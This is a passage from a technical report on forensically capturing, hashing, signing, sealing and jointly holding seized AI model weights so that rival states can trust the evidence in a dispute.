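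2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes, if the link runs at full speed throughout.

A training checkpoint that includes the optimizer's state is about seven times as large as the weights alone. In one common arrangement, it holds a two-byte working copy of each weight, a more precise four-byte copy, and the Adam optimizer's two running averages at four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters. Some developers use more compact formats, so the figure is only a guide.

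| Link speed | Weights only (2 TB) | Training checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 h 27 min | 31 h 7 min |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 min 40 s | 18 min 40 s |

Real copies take longer, because drives may be slower than the link and the investigator should hash each file while copying it. Inspectors working under an agreement could easily spare three hours, but covert agents might not have that long and would be tempted to leave the optimizer's state behind, despite its value as evidence.

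### What model software leaves on a computer

A workstation can hold useful traces outside the model file. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a user's own computer. The experiment used virtual machines set up for the purpose, not seized computers. Murtuza imaged each disk before and after installing the software and downloading models, to isolate the changes those steps made. A script then gave each program ten prompts on Windows and Linux, and Murtuza searched the disks after a normal shutdown.

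LM Studio had saved every prompt and answer, with the times and the model's name. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line, but no answers and no requests from other programs. Murtuza recovered prompts included in the command that launched llama.cpp from the operating system's command history. Prompts typed during an interactive llama.cpp session left nothing on the disk.

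Other traces can help show whose model it is. Ollama keeps a manifest for every model a user downloads, a file that gives the model's name and version and the hashes of its parts. LM Studio puts weights in folders named after the publisher and project on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and some of these folders can remain after the user deletes the weights. An investigator who copies only the weights might miss evidence that they were somebody else's public model.

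All three programs can use a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, the tokenizer and a description of the architecture into one file. This makes it harder to leave an essential part behind. But GGUF files often hold quantized weights, which are stored less precisely to save space. A quantized copy may behave much like the developer's original but will not match it bit for bit.

Murtuza excluded servers and cloud systems from the study and assumed a user who had neither full-disk encryption nor the skills of a state actor. The findings therefore apply to an engineer's desktop but are of little use for a data centre.

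### Recovering a running model from memory

Software normally decrypts weights before it computes with them, so a running machine's memory may hold a readable model even when its drives hold only an encrypted one. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of how to recover a model from memory. The method was meant for cases such as a crashed self-driving car whose model had kept learning after it left the factory, so that no stored copy would match it.

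Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, hold the weights as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The information needed to divide them into layers is in the computer's main memory, so the researchers' tool, AiP, needs an image of both the GPU's memory and main memory.

1. It finds the running Python program in the main-memory image, and then Python's own list of the objects that the program is using.
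2. It searches those objects for the one that represents the model, which gives the name, type and shape of each layer.
3. It looks for the record that describes each array of weights. It throws out records that the program has finished with but not yet overwritten, and records that point to invalid addresses.
4. It follows the remaining records to the right places in the GPU image and reads off the weights.
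5. It builds an empty model of the same shape on the investigator's machine and fills in the recovered numbers.

AiP recovered all 30 models in the main test, which used five image and text models in each of six versions across two software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Each recovered model had exactly the same accuracy on test data as it had on the original machine. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. AiP also recovered ten snapshots, taken five minutes apart, of each of two models that were still training, and these again matched the originals' accuracy.

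Equal accuracy is good evidence that a recovered model behaves like the original, but weaker evidence that every weight is correct, since a few wrong values among millions might not change the score. If the recovered model will be used in a dispute, a laboratory should also test the recovery method on a known model and compare the weights one by one.

Scale is the larger problem. The biggest model in the test had about 94.6 million parameters and ran on a machine with 16 gigabytes of main memory and one GPU. A trillion-parameter model is more than 10,000 times larger. At two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of at least 25 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, and the investigator would need memory images from every chip and from the computers that control them.

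*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, presents a tool that also recovers the model's code from memory, because a customized model's weights are of little use without the code for its unusual layers. The researchers tested the tool on 21 models, including Llama 3, an openly published language model from Meta. It identified the public model from which each customized one derived, in some cases after heavy changes. In an example with a drone, the tool picked out 342 of the 59,054 functions in the memory image as belonging to the model.

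The tool makes the result run by patching a copy of the public model's software with the differences. A custody record should therefore call the result a reconstruction and keep the memory images the laboratory used to make it. Both tools depend on a complete memory image and on common software frameworks. Hardware that encrypts memory or blocks access to it can stop them from working, and a developer worried about theft has good reason to use such hardware.

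### Memory that changes during copying

Most tools copy main memory piece by piece while the machine keeps running, so the finished image combines data from different moments. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured the effect by recording and replaying everything a virtual machine did, which let them track every change the operating system's kernel made during a copy. Earlier researchers had reported that about one image in five was corrupted, but Oliveri and Balzarotti concluded that inconsistencies affect all images made this way. Their test machines had only 4 gigabytes of memory, and they expected machines with more memory to do no better.

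That research covered the operating system's records, not model weights. The weights of a model that is only answering users do not change, so a slow copy of memory should still capture them correctly, but it may not correctly capture the records that show where they are. During training, the weights change at every step, so a slow copy could combine weights from several steps into a model that never existed. AiP's results on models in training are encouraging, but those models were small.

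The software that runs a virtual machine can pause it during the copy, so its contents don't change partway through. On other machines, the investigator should at least log when each image began and ended, and make more than one if time allows.

A memory image may also contain text from the model's users. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of consumer software for serving language models, used unique identifiers to trace prompts. It found that several readable copies of a prompt remained in the server's memory after every answer, and that earlier users' prompts were still there after later requests. Such text could show how people were using the model, but the capturing state would have to decide whether to let outside laboratories see it.

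### Capturing a model on the network

Computers send a file over a network as a stream of small packets, and packet capture records them as they pass some point on it. A typical packet carries at most about 1,460 bytes of the file, so a 2-terabyte model needs roughly 1.4 billion packets. Each packet carries a number that shows its place in the stream, which software can use to reassemble the file.

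A device recording network traffic can miss packets if it falls behind. The sender resends a packet only if the recipient did not receive it, so a packet missed only by the recording device is permanently lost from the recording. One missing packet can contain 730 two-byte weights. Large transfers may also use several connections over different routes, so a device at one point may record only some of the files.

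A model with a few small gaps might still run, and might behave almost normally if somebody filled the gaps with zeros. But its hash would not match the hash of the developer's file, and the accused state could truthfully say that the evidence had been altered after capture.

A developer sending valuable weights would normally encrypt them. A recording of the traffic would then show only which machines communicated, when, and roughly how much they sent. A 2-terabyte transfer could be a trillion-parameter model or any other data of that size. Modern encryption usually creates fresh keys for each session and then discards them, so obtaining a server's permanent key later would not decrypt an old recording. If the capturing state did hold the session keys, the accused state could still object, because anyone with those keys could also fabricate traffic that decrypts correctly.

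Even a complete and readable capture is not yet a model file. Software has to sort the packets, drop duplicates, choose between packets that conflict, decrypt the stream and join the pieces. The reassembled file is therefore the product of many choices, and the capturing state should record them:

- the original packet recording, unchanged;
- where the recording device was, how accurate its clock was, and how many packets it reported losing;
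- the software used for reassembly, with its version and settings;
- any decryption, and how the software handled duplicates and conflicts;
- every gap, and whatever the examiners put in its place.

A second laboratory needs the captured packets to rebuild the file and compare it with the first reassembled copy. If it receives only the finished file, it can check whether the file has changed since reassembly, but not whether it was reassembled correctly.

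### What to copy first

Investigators usually start with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's nine-level ranking follows this rule. The chips' working memory is at the top, followed by the text assembled for the current request, network traffic in transit, the host computer's main memory, logs, the document stores a model consults, the saved records of AI agents and, near the bottom, the weights.

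The top of the ranking fits a seized model fairly well. Investigators can't record network traffic after the fact, so a capture has to be running before the transfer starts. They should copy memory before shutting down a machine, since a shutdown erases the running model from memory and may lock the machine's encrypted drives. They should also copy logs early because many systems overwrite old entries.

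Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering the temporary results of a single request from AI chips' memory largely aspirational. Weights, however, stay in that memory for as long as the model is loaded, which is why AiP could find them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also expect the text of a request to be lost unless somebody logs it, but *The Illusion of Local Privacy* found prompts in main memory well after the model had answered.

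The usual rule of copying memory before storage is least convincing for model weights. Stored weights last a long time if left alone, but a developer who notices the investigators can delete them in minutes. Copying memory also often requires running new software on the machine, which could crash it. If the stored weights are readable and time is short, I expect a sensible team would copy them first and log why it departed from the usual order.

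### What to take with the weights

Weights may not run on their own, and even if they do, they are not enough to answer most questions about their history. The table lists the other material worth copying.

| Material | What examiners can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Configuration | How the layers fit together, and whether the model uses all its weights on every token |
| Tokenizer | How the developer's system turned text into the numbers that the model expects |
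| Serving code and settings, including standing instructions | Whether the laboratory is running the model as the developer ran it |
| Serving logs | Whether anyone used this model, when, and for what |
| Training logs and settings | How many tokens the developer trained on, over what period and on how many chips |
| Earlier checkpoints | Whether the weights developed step by step in this developer's training run |
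| Optimizer state | Whether the files came from training, and whether training could have resumed from them |
| Training data and its records | What the developer taught the model, and where the material came from |

The configuration, tokenizer and code are small, so there is rarely a good reason not to copy them. Training logs are also relatively small, and they can include the number of training tokens, which examiners need to estimate the computation used in training. Someone could forge a log, but examiners can test it by running an earlier checkpoint and comparing its performance with the results logged for that step.

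Earlier checkpoints take the most storage and time to copy. Ten full ones for a trillion-parameter model would take up 140 terabytes and need 31 hours over a 10-gigabit link. Leaving out the optimizer state reduces that to 20 terabytes and about four and a half hours. If there is time to copy only some of them, a few from widely separated points in training would show more of the model's development than several consecutive ones. Copying one checkpoint in full would preserve a sample of the optimizer state.

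## Hashes, signatures and timestamps

After investigators copy a model, others need to be able to check that nobody has changed the copy. The usual tool is a hash, which a program computes by applying a fixed set of instructions to the file's contents (Netherlands Forensic Institute, 2018). The widely used SHA-256 function always produces a 32-byte hash, normally written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line settings file or a 2-terabyte model.

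There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash, but a good hash function makes such files practically impossible to find. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash as an existing one. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

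Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, because an attacker can compare each new file with all the earlier ones. For an ideal hash of n bits, a collision takes about 2^(n/2) attempts and a second preimage about 2^n. For SHA-256 these figures are 2^128 and 2^256, both far too many to be feasible.

### Why MD5 and SHA-1 are a poor choice

ISO/IEC 27037 says that a function for verifying copies should never give a match for two different sets of data. It names two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, as common examples, although both can now give such matches, known as collisions. *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms*, from SWGDE, a working group of digital forensics specialists, dates the first practical public attack on MD5 to 2004 and the first successful SHA-1 collision to 2017. These attacks create two new files that match each other, but they cannot produce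 a match for a file that already exists.

For that reason, SWGDE still accepted both functions for checking integrity in 2019, but advised everyone to move to SHA-3 or the newer SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. In *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018*, Schneier (2018) called the reasoning in an earlier draft technically correct. That reasoning suits a police case in which nobody prepared the suspect's files so that they could be swapped later, but it is much less suitable when each side suspects the other of having done so.

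Suppose a developer expecting an inspection makes two model files with the same MD5 hash, one forbidden and one harmless. Inspectors copy the forbidden file, and both sides sign a record of its hash. Later, the developer produces the harmless file and claims the inspectors copied that one. Both files match the signed hash, so the record cannot settle the dispute. The accused state could also claim that the capturing state planted one of two matching files and later swapped in the other.

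In a stronger form of the attack, the forger starts with two quite different files and adds a short run of calculated bytes to each so that their hashes match. Researchers demonstrated this on MD5 in 2007 and on SHA-1 in 2020, after SWGDE had published its position. A large weights file has plenty of room for the extra bytes. Using SHA-256 avoids the problem with almost no extra effort. Recording a SHA-3 hash as well would protect the evidence if someone later found a weakness in either algorithm.

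### From a list of hashes to a tree

A large model comes in many files, so investigators hash each one and put the results in a list, or manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a format in which each entry contains a file's path and hash. Hashing the list gives one 32-byte value for the whole model, and this value changes if anyone alters, adds, removes or renames a file. Both sides have to agree on the order of the entries, because reordering them changes the hash.

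For a model in 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, the list contains only 12.8 kilobytes of hashes. But an examiner needs a complete 5-gigabyte file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows much smaller checks. For a 2-terabyte model, it works as follows:

1. The investigator divides the data into blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). This gives 1,907,349 blocks, the last of them only partly full.
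2. A program hashes every block. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 953,675 hashes. An agreed rule covers any hash without a partner.
4. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. That takes 21 rounds, because 1,907,349 lies between 2²⁰ and 2²¹.

To prove that a block belongs to the model, the custodian hands over the block, its position and the neighbouring hash at each of the 21 levels. The examiner hashes the block, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the root in the custody record, the block was in the original file at that position. The neighbouring hashes total 672 bytes (21 × 32), compared with 61 megabytes for a list of all the block hashes. The custodian does not have to show any other block.

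Two laboratories can also use the tree to find where their copies differ. They compare the roots, then the two hashes below, and follow the branch that does not match until they reach the block that differs.

An outside auditor could use the tree to check that a custodian still holds the original, by asking for blocks at random. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing or altered, k random requests detect the problem with probability

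P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the blocks were affected, 300 random requests would detect the problem about 95% of the time. If only one block were affected, the chance of detection would be about 0.016%, and one block can hold 524,288 two-byte weights. Random checks are therefore likely to find extensive damage but miss a small deliberate edit, so checking for one requires hashing the whole file.

### The same weights in a different file

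Developers store weights in several file formats. Converting a model from one format to another can change the header, the order of the arrays, the padding between them and the number of files, which changes the hash even if every weight stays the same. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found this when they converted a published Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. With the converter version that the publisher had named, they reproduced the publisher's file bit for bit. A newer version produced identical weights but wrote a different description into the file.

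Examiners can compare weights stored in different files by hashing each tensor (one array of weights) separately. They first have to agree on each tensor's name, shape and number format, and on the order of its values and bytes. They then sort the tensors by name and combine the hashes in a list or tree. Liu and Tsai compared tensors with SHA-256 in this way, ignoring the header because one program had written a local file path into it. Some converters also rename tensors, merge them or swap rows and columns, so examiners would need a written procedure for undoing each change. They should also keep the ordinary file hashes, because tensor hashes do not cover the tokenizer or settings.

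Tensor hashing fails when someone reduces the precision of the weights. Quantizing them to about four bits rounds the values, and many different originals can round to the same result, so nobody can recover the original weights or their hashes from the smaller file. But converting two-byte numbers to four-byte ones loses nothing, so an examiner can convert them back before hashing.

An examiner who has the original weights can repeat the rounding and see whether the files match. Liu and Tsai tried this with four popular models whose publisher had released the full-precision weights and calibration data and named the software version. They could not reproduce any of the four-bit files from that information alone. The publisher had not specified the precision chosen for each tensor or a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c.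 With both details, they reproduced seven of eight files (four-bit and eight-bit) exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

An exact match would therefore be strong evidence that a seized quantized file came from particular weights, but a mismatch would mean little unless the examiner knew all the settings. Accepting a near match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, benign differences between computers could hide random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit.

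### Signing a model

A digital signature links a hash to the holder of a private key. The signer uses the key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the capturing state signs the hash of the seized copy, it cannot quietly present a different version later. A signature from the developer would be more valuable, because the capturing state could not produce one without the developer's private key. The accused state might answer that the hackers who took the weights also took the key.

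AI companies have begun to sign the models they distribute. The main specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS signature covers a manifest that lists the hash of each file in the model's folder. OpenSSF's software accepts any model format, and signers can use ordinary key pairs, certificates they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a free signing service.

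NVIDIA, an early adopter of model signing, has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The developers released version 1.0 of the signing software that April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025) and presented the specification in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). In September, the Coalition for Secure AI published guidance for model makers and users, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

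Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to set up checks on downloaded models themselves, although Red Hat was shipping a tool that could do the checking automatically. By July 2026 the project was also looking at datasets and AI agent workflows, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

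All this helps most with published models. If a seized file carries NVIDIA's valid signature, for example, examiners can quickly recognise it as a public download. A developer hiding a forbidden model has no reason to publish a signature for it, though its internal systems may sign checkpoints automatically.

Signatures also stop matching after a conversion. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation needs new hashes and a new signature, and proposes computing them on GPUs because ordinary processors are slow with models of a terabyte or more. Whoever converts the weights can sign the new file, but that signature does not show that the file came from the signed original.

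### Signatures that someone may later be able to forge

A dispute over evidence can continue after the cryptography protecting that evidence is no longer secure. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company named the algorithms or published its methods. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

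Outside experts disagree about which signatures to worry about. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signature systems use, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the alternatives it now recommends.

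Anyone who could work out a signer's private key from the public key could sign a false custody record in the signer's name and backdate it. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, or 3072-bit RSA or the P-384 elliptic curve where ML-DSA cannot yet be used. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the US standards institute's approach to the move to post-quantum cryptography.

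Newer schemes can have flaws too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. According to Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the attack cut the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. Evidence meant to last for years should therefore carry signatures from two unrelated schemes. One could be SLH-DSA, a standard scheme that relies only on hash functions. The NSA passages that Valsorda quotes list no hash functions among the algorithms of concern.

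### Timestamps and public logs

The date on a computer file is weak evidence because anyone can change the computer's clock. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside party. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the investigator sends a timestamp authority a hash of the model, but not the model itself. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns them. A capturing state could get timestamps from authorities in several countries, including one that the accused state already uses. Before the authority's signature scheme becomes weak, the custodian should get a new authority to issue a timestamp covering both the hash and the old timestamp.

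An append-only log is a public list that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones unnoticed. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root after each addition. If the operator later deletes or edits an entry, the tree is no longer consistent with the earlier roots. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes clear that this exposes the change only if someone other than the operator has kept those roots. The operator might also show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders need to compare the versions they have seen.

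Sigstore combines these methods. It checks the signer's identity through an online login and records the signature in a log (*Sentry*, 2025). In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) accepts that the log is centralized but does not consider this a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch it.

Sigstore's certificates last about ten minutes, so anyone checking a signature later needs a timestamp or log entry showing that it was made while the certificate was valid. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how Sigstore's software accepted a faulty public key under which one fixed signature was valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen login token could have gone on producing valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and the maintainers fixed it the same day. A custody record should therefore state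 which version of the software checked each signature, so that examiners can repeat the check if a flaw is later found in that version.

| Method | What it shows | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | Whoever kept the earlier hash |
| Signature | The holder of a private key signed this hash | The holder to protect the key, and whoever confirms whose key it is |
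| RFC 3161 timestamp | The hash existed by the stated time | The authority to keep its clock accurate, protect its key and act honestly |
| Append-only log | The hash was in the log by the time of a given root | Outsiders to keep old roots and compare them |

A capturing state may worry that publishing a hash would expose its operation. Nobody can rebuild a model from the hash, but the developer could hash its own files and recognise a match. To prevent this, the state can hash the model's root together with a long random number, publish only the result, and reveal the number when it presents the evidence. It should also account for every hash it published at the time, since otherwise it could publish hashes of fifty altered versions and later choose the most convenient one.

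### Tampering before the first hash

A hash taken after capture shows only that nobody has changed the file since. SWGDE therefore recommends hashing as early as possible during collection, and notes that the hash also has to be stored securely.

Suppose agents get into a developer's storage system at 02:00 and finish copying a 2-terabyte model at 02:27. Their software hashes the data as it arrives, and by 02:30 they have sent the root to three timestamp authorities. They can do this even if it takes days to bring the drive home, because the root is only 64 characters long. If they did get in at 02:00, anyone who tampered with the copy had to do so in those 30 minutes. If they had instead hashed the drive at a laboratory three weeks later, the accused state could argue that someone might have altered it in the meantime.

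The timestamps establish only the end of this period. In an agreed inspection, the developer's staff would see it begin. After a covert seizure, the accused state could claim that the agents had been inside the system for months. To rebut this, the capturing state would need something in the copy that did not exist earlier, such as a server log entry from the night of the seizure that other records confirm.

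In half an hour, someone could edit a settings file or copy in a forgery prepared beforehand, but could not substantially retrain a trillion-parameter model.

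## Seals, transfers and the custody log

Once outsiders hold the first hash, it will reveal any later change to the files, but it cannot show who made the change or restore data from a wiped drive. Seals and a custody log help protect the drive on its way to the laboratory and narrow down who could have tampered with it.

### What the log has to record

Handlers should open the log as soon as they collect an item and keep it up to date until they return or destroy the item. NIST's *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025) sets out the log's minimum contents under five headings. The committee had physical evidence in mind, but the headings also suit a drive that holds a model.

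| Heading | Minimum contents | Example for a seized model |
|---|---|---|
| What | Unique identifier, case number, number and type of items, short description | Drive D1, one solid-state drive holding 400 model files |
| Who | The collector, each recipient and everyone who carried out a transfer | Officer 17 handed D1 to officer 23 |
| When | Times of collection, of each movement, and of each opening and closing of the package | Copy finished 02:27, package sealed 02:41 |
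| Where | Places of collection and storage, down to the shelf | Developer's data centre, then vault 2, shelf 4 |
| Why | Reason for holding the item | Suspected breach of a limit on training |

The committee also oversaw a survey of 1,443 people, nearly all of whom handled evidence themselves. While 96% said their organisation recorded an item's movements, only 66% said it recorded the reasons. A capturing state should record both, because its rival would quickly question any unexplained removal from the vault.

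Handlers sometimes have to alter evidence to obtain it. To copy files from a live server, for example, agents may have to run a program that changes the server's memory and adds entries to its logs. According to INTERPOL's *Global Guidelines for Digital Forensics Laboratories* (2019), only competent staff should do this, and they should justify the action, record it and have a colleague witness it if possible. The log entry should state which program and version was run, who ran it, what it changed and why the change was unavoidable.

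INTERPOL also recommends labels that connect each part to the item it came from. If the drive is labeled D1, its third checkpoint could be D1-C3, and a laboratory's second copy of that checkpoint could be D1-C3-W2. A handler who finds a mistake in the log should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place.

Some researchers propose keeping the log on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and none controls alone. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide for NIST, judged this too burdensome for most evidence units. *Cadena de Custodia* (Lavín and Llanos, 2025) reviewed published schemes and found that none clearly matched its features to the clauses of ISO/IEC 27037. Rival states have a better reason than a police force to want a log that neither side controls, but they could get most of the benefit by both signing every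 entry and each keeping a copy.

### Documents for a transfer

Annex B of ISO/IEC 27037 covers the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. The annex is "informative", which means that it gives advice and sets no binding requirements. INTERPOL's sample forms and checklists show what a practical set of documents might contain:

- a request that describes the case, the items and the legal authority for examining them;
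- a registration form, signed by both parties, with each item's label, serial number and any defects;
- photographs of each item as it arrived;
- a worksheet on the copying, with the equipment, software version, errors and hash, and the times shown by the seized computer's clock and the examiner's;
- the chain-of-custody record.

The two clock readings let examiners correct the timestamps on the seized files if the developer's clock was wrong. The worksheet also has a signature line for the person releasing the machine, which agents on a covert operation would have to leave blank.

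CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European specification, defines a digital format for custody records of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive evidence. The format covers who holds the evidence, when and where it changed hands, how handlers packed it and the status of each transfer point. States that already use it for chemical samples could adapt it for model weights by adding hashes.

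### Sealing and copying the drive

INTERPOL advises handlers to seal an item before it changes hands, so both parties can show that nobody else accessed it in transit. NIST's committee recommends two kinds of seal. Strong tape or a heat seal keeps the package shut, and a strip of fragile tape over the opening breaks if somebody lifts it. The collector signs and dates across the strip and onto the package, which makes the strip harder to replace unnoticed. Many evidence bags also have a printed serial number. If the log omits this number, a thief can swap the torn bag for a new one.

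The recipient should compare the package with its documents before accepting it, and should be free to refuse it. A custodian might reasonably overlook a spelling mistake in the description, but not a seal number that differs from the one in the log.

Hashing the whole model again at each handover would give a stronger check. At 500 megabytes per second, a computer needs about 67 minutes to read and hash 2 terabytes, and nearly eight hours for a 14-terabyte training checkpoint. The handler also has to open the package, which creates another opportunity for tampering. On a journey with several short stops, the couriers could check only the seals at each stop and hash the files again on arrival, or earlier if a seal looked damaged.

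At the laboratory, a technician copies the seized drive through a write blocker and confirms that the hashes of the drive and the copy match. This copy becomes the master copy. The laboratory seals the drive and the master copy and makes working copies for the examiners. Under INTERPOL's guidelines, anyone who opens a sealed item must reseal it, then sign and date the new seal.

A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because a storage error can also cause one. Guttman and colleagues recommend keeping several copies so that a custodian can replace a damaged one. They also warn that anyone who can reach both the evidence and its stored hash could alter the evidence and overwrite the hash. Examiners should therefore not control the stored hashes.

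### Storage that lasts as long as the dispute

Russia was still disputing evidence from Syria nine years after some of the attacks, so a custodian has to plan to store evidence for many years. Guttman and colleagues give conservative figures for how long unpowered media remain reliably readable: less than a year for solid-state drives, 20 years for tape and at least a century for M-DISC, a durable type of optical disc. They accept ordinary hard disks for long-term storage in one passage but give them less than two years in a table.

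Covert agents would probably choose a solid-state drive because it is small and fast. The laboratory should copy the drive's contents to another medium within months. Tape is the practical choice for a large model. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would fill nearly 3,000 ordinary DVDs but would fit on one modern tape cartridge. The store can be at office temperature and humidity but should be free of dust, vibration and strong magnets. The custodian should keep the evidence off the internet, log everyone who has access, and store a backup at another site.

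### How nuclear inspectors use seals

IAEA inspectors use seals to find out whether a state has opened a container or restarted equipment between visits. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small case in two halves, and the agency records the unique scratches inside the case before issuing it. To apply the seal, an inspector threads a wire through the closure and snaps the two halves together over the wire's ends. On a later visit, an inspector cuts the wire and sends the seal to Vienna, where technicians look for damage and compare the scratches with the record.

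Inspectors can check other seals on the spot. One kind uses a bundle of optical fibres and cuts some of them at random as it closes. The inspector shines light through the rest, photographs the pattern, and compares it at the next visit. An electronic version sends light through a fibre loop and records the time whenever somebody opens the loop. Cameras often cover the same area so that the agency still has information if one device fails.

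None of these seals is strong enough to keep a state out. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals at Yongbyon, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods were stored, and soon expelled the inspectors. The agency could tell from the broken seals that it could no longer vouch for the fuel, but not what North Korea had done with it. In January 2006 Iran removed seals at its Natanz enrichment plant while inspectors watched. Both governments acted openly and argued about their right to do so, so neither case tested whether a seal would expose a secret opening. Security researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested this and defeated well over a hundred kinds of seal, often within minutes and with simple tools.

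After a seal fails, nuclear inspectors can measure the material again. In 2003 looters broke into a uranium store near Tuwaitha in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency returned that June to count and weigh what was left, and reported that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds might be missing from a store of hundreds of tonnes. Rehashing a model is quicker and more exact, provided someone trustworthy recorded the original hash.

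### Custody shared by two rivals

Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, have run a joint inspection agency since 1991. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and the agency shares some seals and cameras with the IAEA. Two states in a dispute over a model could adopt parts of this arrangement.

Each state would seal the package that holds the master copy and photograph both seals. To open the package secretly, the capturing state would have to replace its own seal and forge the other state's. The vault could have two locks, with one key for each state. A third state or an international organisation could run the vault, and INTERPOL already mentions notaries and courts as places to keep forensic copies. A team from each state would attend every opening and film it, and both teams would sign the hash of the video before leaving. The video alone would be weak evidence, because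 AI can now produce convincing false footage.

Encryption would let the custodian store the model without being able to read it. Guttman and colleagues suggest split keys for police who hold seized cryptocurrency, so that no employee can take it alone. The same method would suit a model. If each state had half the key, either could block access by refusing to cooperate or claiming to have lost its half. A two-out-of-three scheme avoids this. The key is a number K, smaller than some large prime p. A computer picks another number a at random and calculates three shares:

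sᵢ = K + a × i (mod p), for i = 1, 2, 3

Each of the two states gets one share of the key K, and the custodian gets the third. The shares are points on a line, and any two of them determine the line and therefore K. For instance, the first two give K = 2s₁ − s₂ (mod p). No one can learn anything about K from a single share. The custodian and one state could open the file even if the other state refused, so both states would have to accept that risk beforehand. Anyone could check the encrypted file against its hash without the key.

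These measures protect only the jointly held copy. The capturing state could keep as many other copies as it liked, and the two sides would still need test equipment that both trusted. The accused state might also refuse to take part. It could call the files stolen property and demand their return, or fear that sealing the package would look like an admission that the model was its own. A written agreement that taking part concedes nothing would remove that fear, but it would not settle the claim that the files were stolen.

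### Gaps in the record

In American courts, gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of evidence and not whether a court admits it, as the Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). The party offering an item has to give enough reason to believe the item is what it claims, and the judge or jury then decides how much the gap matters. NIST's committee takes a stricter view, that a broken chain could make evidence inadmissible.

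Courts tend to be stricter about items that are easy to swap, such as white powder, than about items with a serial number, such as guns. In *Graham v. State* (1970), for example, Indiana's supreme court overturned a narcotics conviction because the prosecution had not accounted for the powder throughout. A model file is also easy to swap undetected until someone hashes it, after which the hash identifies it much as a serial number identifies a gun. If independent parties hold the first hash and the file still matches it, a week missing from the log casts little doubt on the file's integrity. Someone may have copied the model during that week, but nobody has changed it. Even an hour missing before the first hash is more serious, because no later check can show whether the file was changed in that time.

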